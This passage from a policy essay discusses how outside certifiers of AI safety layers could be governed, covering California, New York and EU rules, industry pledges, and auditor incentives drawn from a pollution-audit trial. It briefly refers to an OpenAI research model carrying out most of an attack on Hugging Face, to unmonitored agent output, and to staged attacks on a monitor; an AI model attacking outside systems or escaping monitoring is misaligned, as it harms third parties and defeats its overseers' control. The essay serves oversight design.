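Current rules on AI mostly concern a developer's overall management of risk, and they seldom reach a single layer.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework and disclose how they use outside assessors, but does not make them hire any. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and prompt reports of serious incidents, with a state office to oversee them. California's SB 813, as introduced, would have licensed certifiers and given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits over injury and property damage. AB 1405, a more modest California bill, would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

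Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. How much an auditor learns about one layer depends on the standard they apply. If the standard is the developer's own framework, the findings can be no more precise than the framework's wording. For example, OpenAI's framework states that environments are "continuously monitored". An auditor could confirm this from a company's network security tools even if nobody was reading what its agents wrote, as happened during ExploitGym. Annual audits are also infrequent for layers that can change within weeks.

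The European Union comes closest to requiring outside tests. Its AI Act obliges the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which calls for independent outside evaluators as well as internal ones. A company can do without the outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it has searched and found nobody suitable. The code also expects evaluators to have suitable access, which can include versions of a model with few safeguards. That access would help someone test the remaining layers separately, but the code does not oblige anyone to certify them. The European Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, so an outside evaluation can happen without the developer choosing the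 evaluator.

The EU's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, include a duty to report serious incidents. August points out that this duty will not apply until December 2027 and will not cover near misses. She wants audits to cover test environments, where the Hugging Face and Irregular incidents began, as well as released products.

In the White House accord of September 2026, most of the largest American AI companies pledged to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. OpenAI describes its commitment as independent assessment of its safety controls, according to ITPro, and presents its four agreements as a way to meet it. The phrase "safety controls" could well cover individual layers, but the accord is voluntary, and each company picks its evaluator and agrees on the scope.

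Two other proposals were under discussion that September. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI was backing the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives that would require developers to embed outside evaluators. Leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry standards body to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had suggested in July that it resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which American stockbrokers fund through fees and a government agency supervises. The talks had not produced a body by mid-September. Tests before release would also not have covered a model like the one that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was using that model only for research.

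Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour by themselves. Somebody must also have the power to make the company fix the problems testers find. For safety layers, a fairly simple rule could be that a team may not rely on a layer whose certificate has lapsed, and that any work depending on that layer must stop until another safeguard is in place.

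### Pooled fees, assigned auditors, rotation and liability

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year trial of a different system with the state's regulator. They assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy.

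Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. The trial changed several things together, so its results cannot show which mattered most. Measuring smoke again is also much easier than repeating 600 staged attacks on a monitor. Still, the result is encouraging, because many of the same auditors worked under both systems and became more honest when their incentives changed.

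AI developers could copy most of this. Each would pay into a fund in proportion to its size, and an outside body would assign certifiers to layers and pay them from the fund. The main danger is that developers would try to influence whoever ran the fund, so they should not control its board. Scholl objects that assigning verifiers at random removes the competition that was supposed to produce better tests. That is true if every verifier gets the same share of the work, but the body could repeat a sample of tests and assign more layers to the verifiers whose results held up, so that they competed on accuracy rather than leniency.

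Rotation limits the friendships and habits that can make certifiers less independent. American rules require the lead partner on a company's audit to step aside after five years, and European rules generally require listed companies to change their audit firm after ten. Certifiers of AI developers would need shorter terms, since four months in a placement is long enough to make friends. But replacing the whole certifying organisation would be difficult, because few others could take over and a new team would have to learn a complicated system from the beginning. It would be better to rotate individuals within the organisation and have the old and new teams overlap for a few weeks.

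Liability gives certifiers a financial reason to be strict, but they can't lose more than they own. Suppose a certifier earns $5 million a year from a developer, and a lenient certificate adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of an accident that costs $2 billion. The expected harm is $20 million a year, so a certifier liable for all of it would do better to give up the client. But if the certifier owns only $30 million, its expected loss is $300,000 a year, and it would still profit from leniency. Small nonprofits are in a similar position, and large firms may escape lightly for other reasons. Scholl mentions that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of just $745,000.

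Compulsory insurance would make the threat more credible, because the insurer could pay more than the certifier and would have a reason to check the certifier's work. Without records of past failures, though, insurers would find the risk hard to price and might charge more than a nonprofit could afford. It therefore seems better to put most of the liability on the developer, which has more money and controls the system. According to ITPro, California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A developer that faces such claims has a reason to want an accurate certificate. SB 813 and the Fathom plan would weaken that reason by shielding certified developers from lawsuits, because a developer would then benefit from even an inaccurate certificate.

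Of these four remedies, pooled fees and assigned certifiers look the most useful. They work best together, because pooling fees does not stop a developer from choosing a lenient certifier, and a developer that controls the fee can still put pressure on an assigned one. Neither remedy gives the certifier access. Anthropic and OpenAI can each decline to renew the present arrangements when they expire, so the certifier would also need a legal right to inspect the layer and its logs and to speak to the people who run it.
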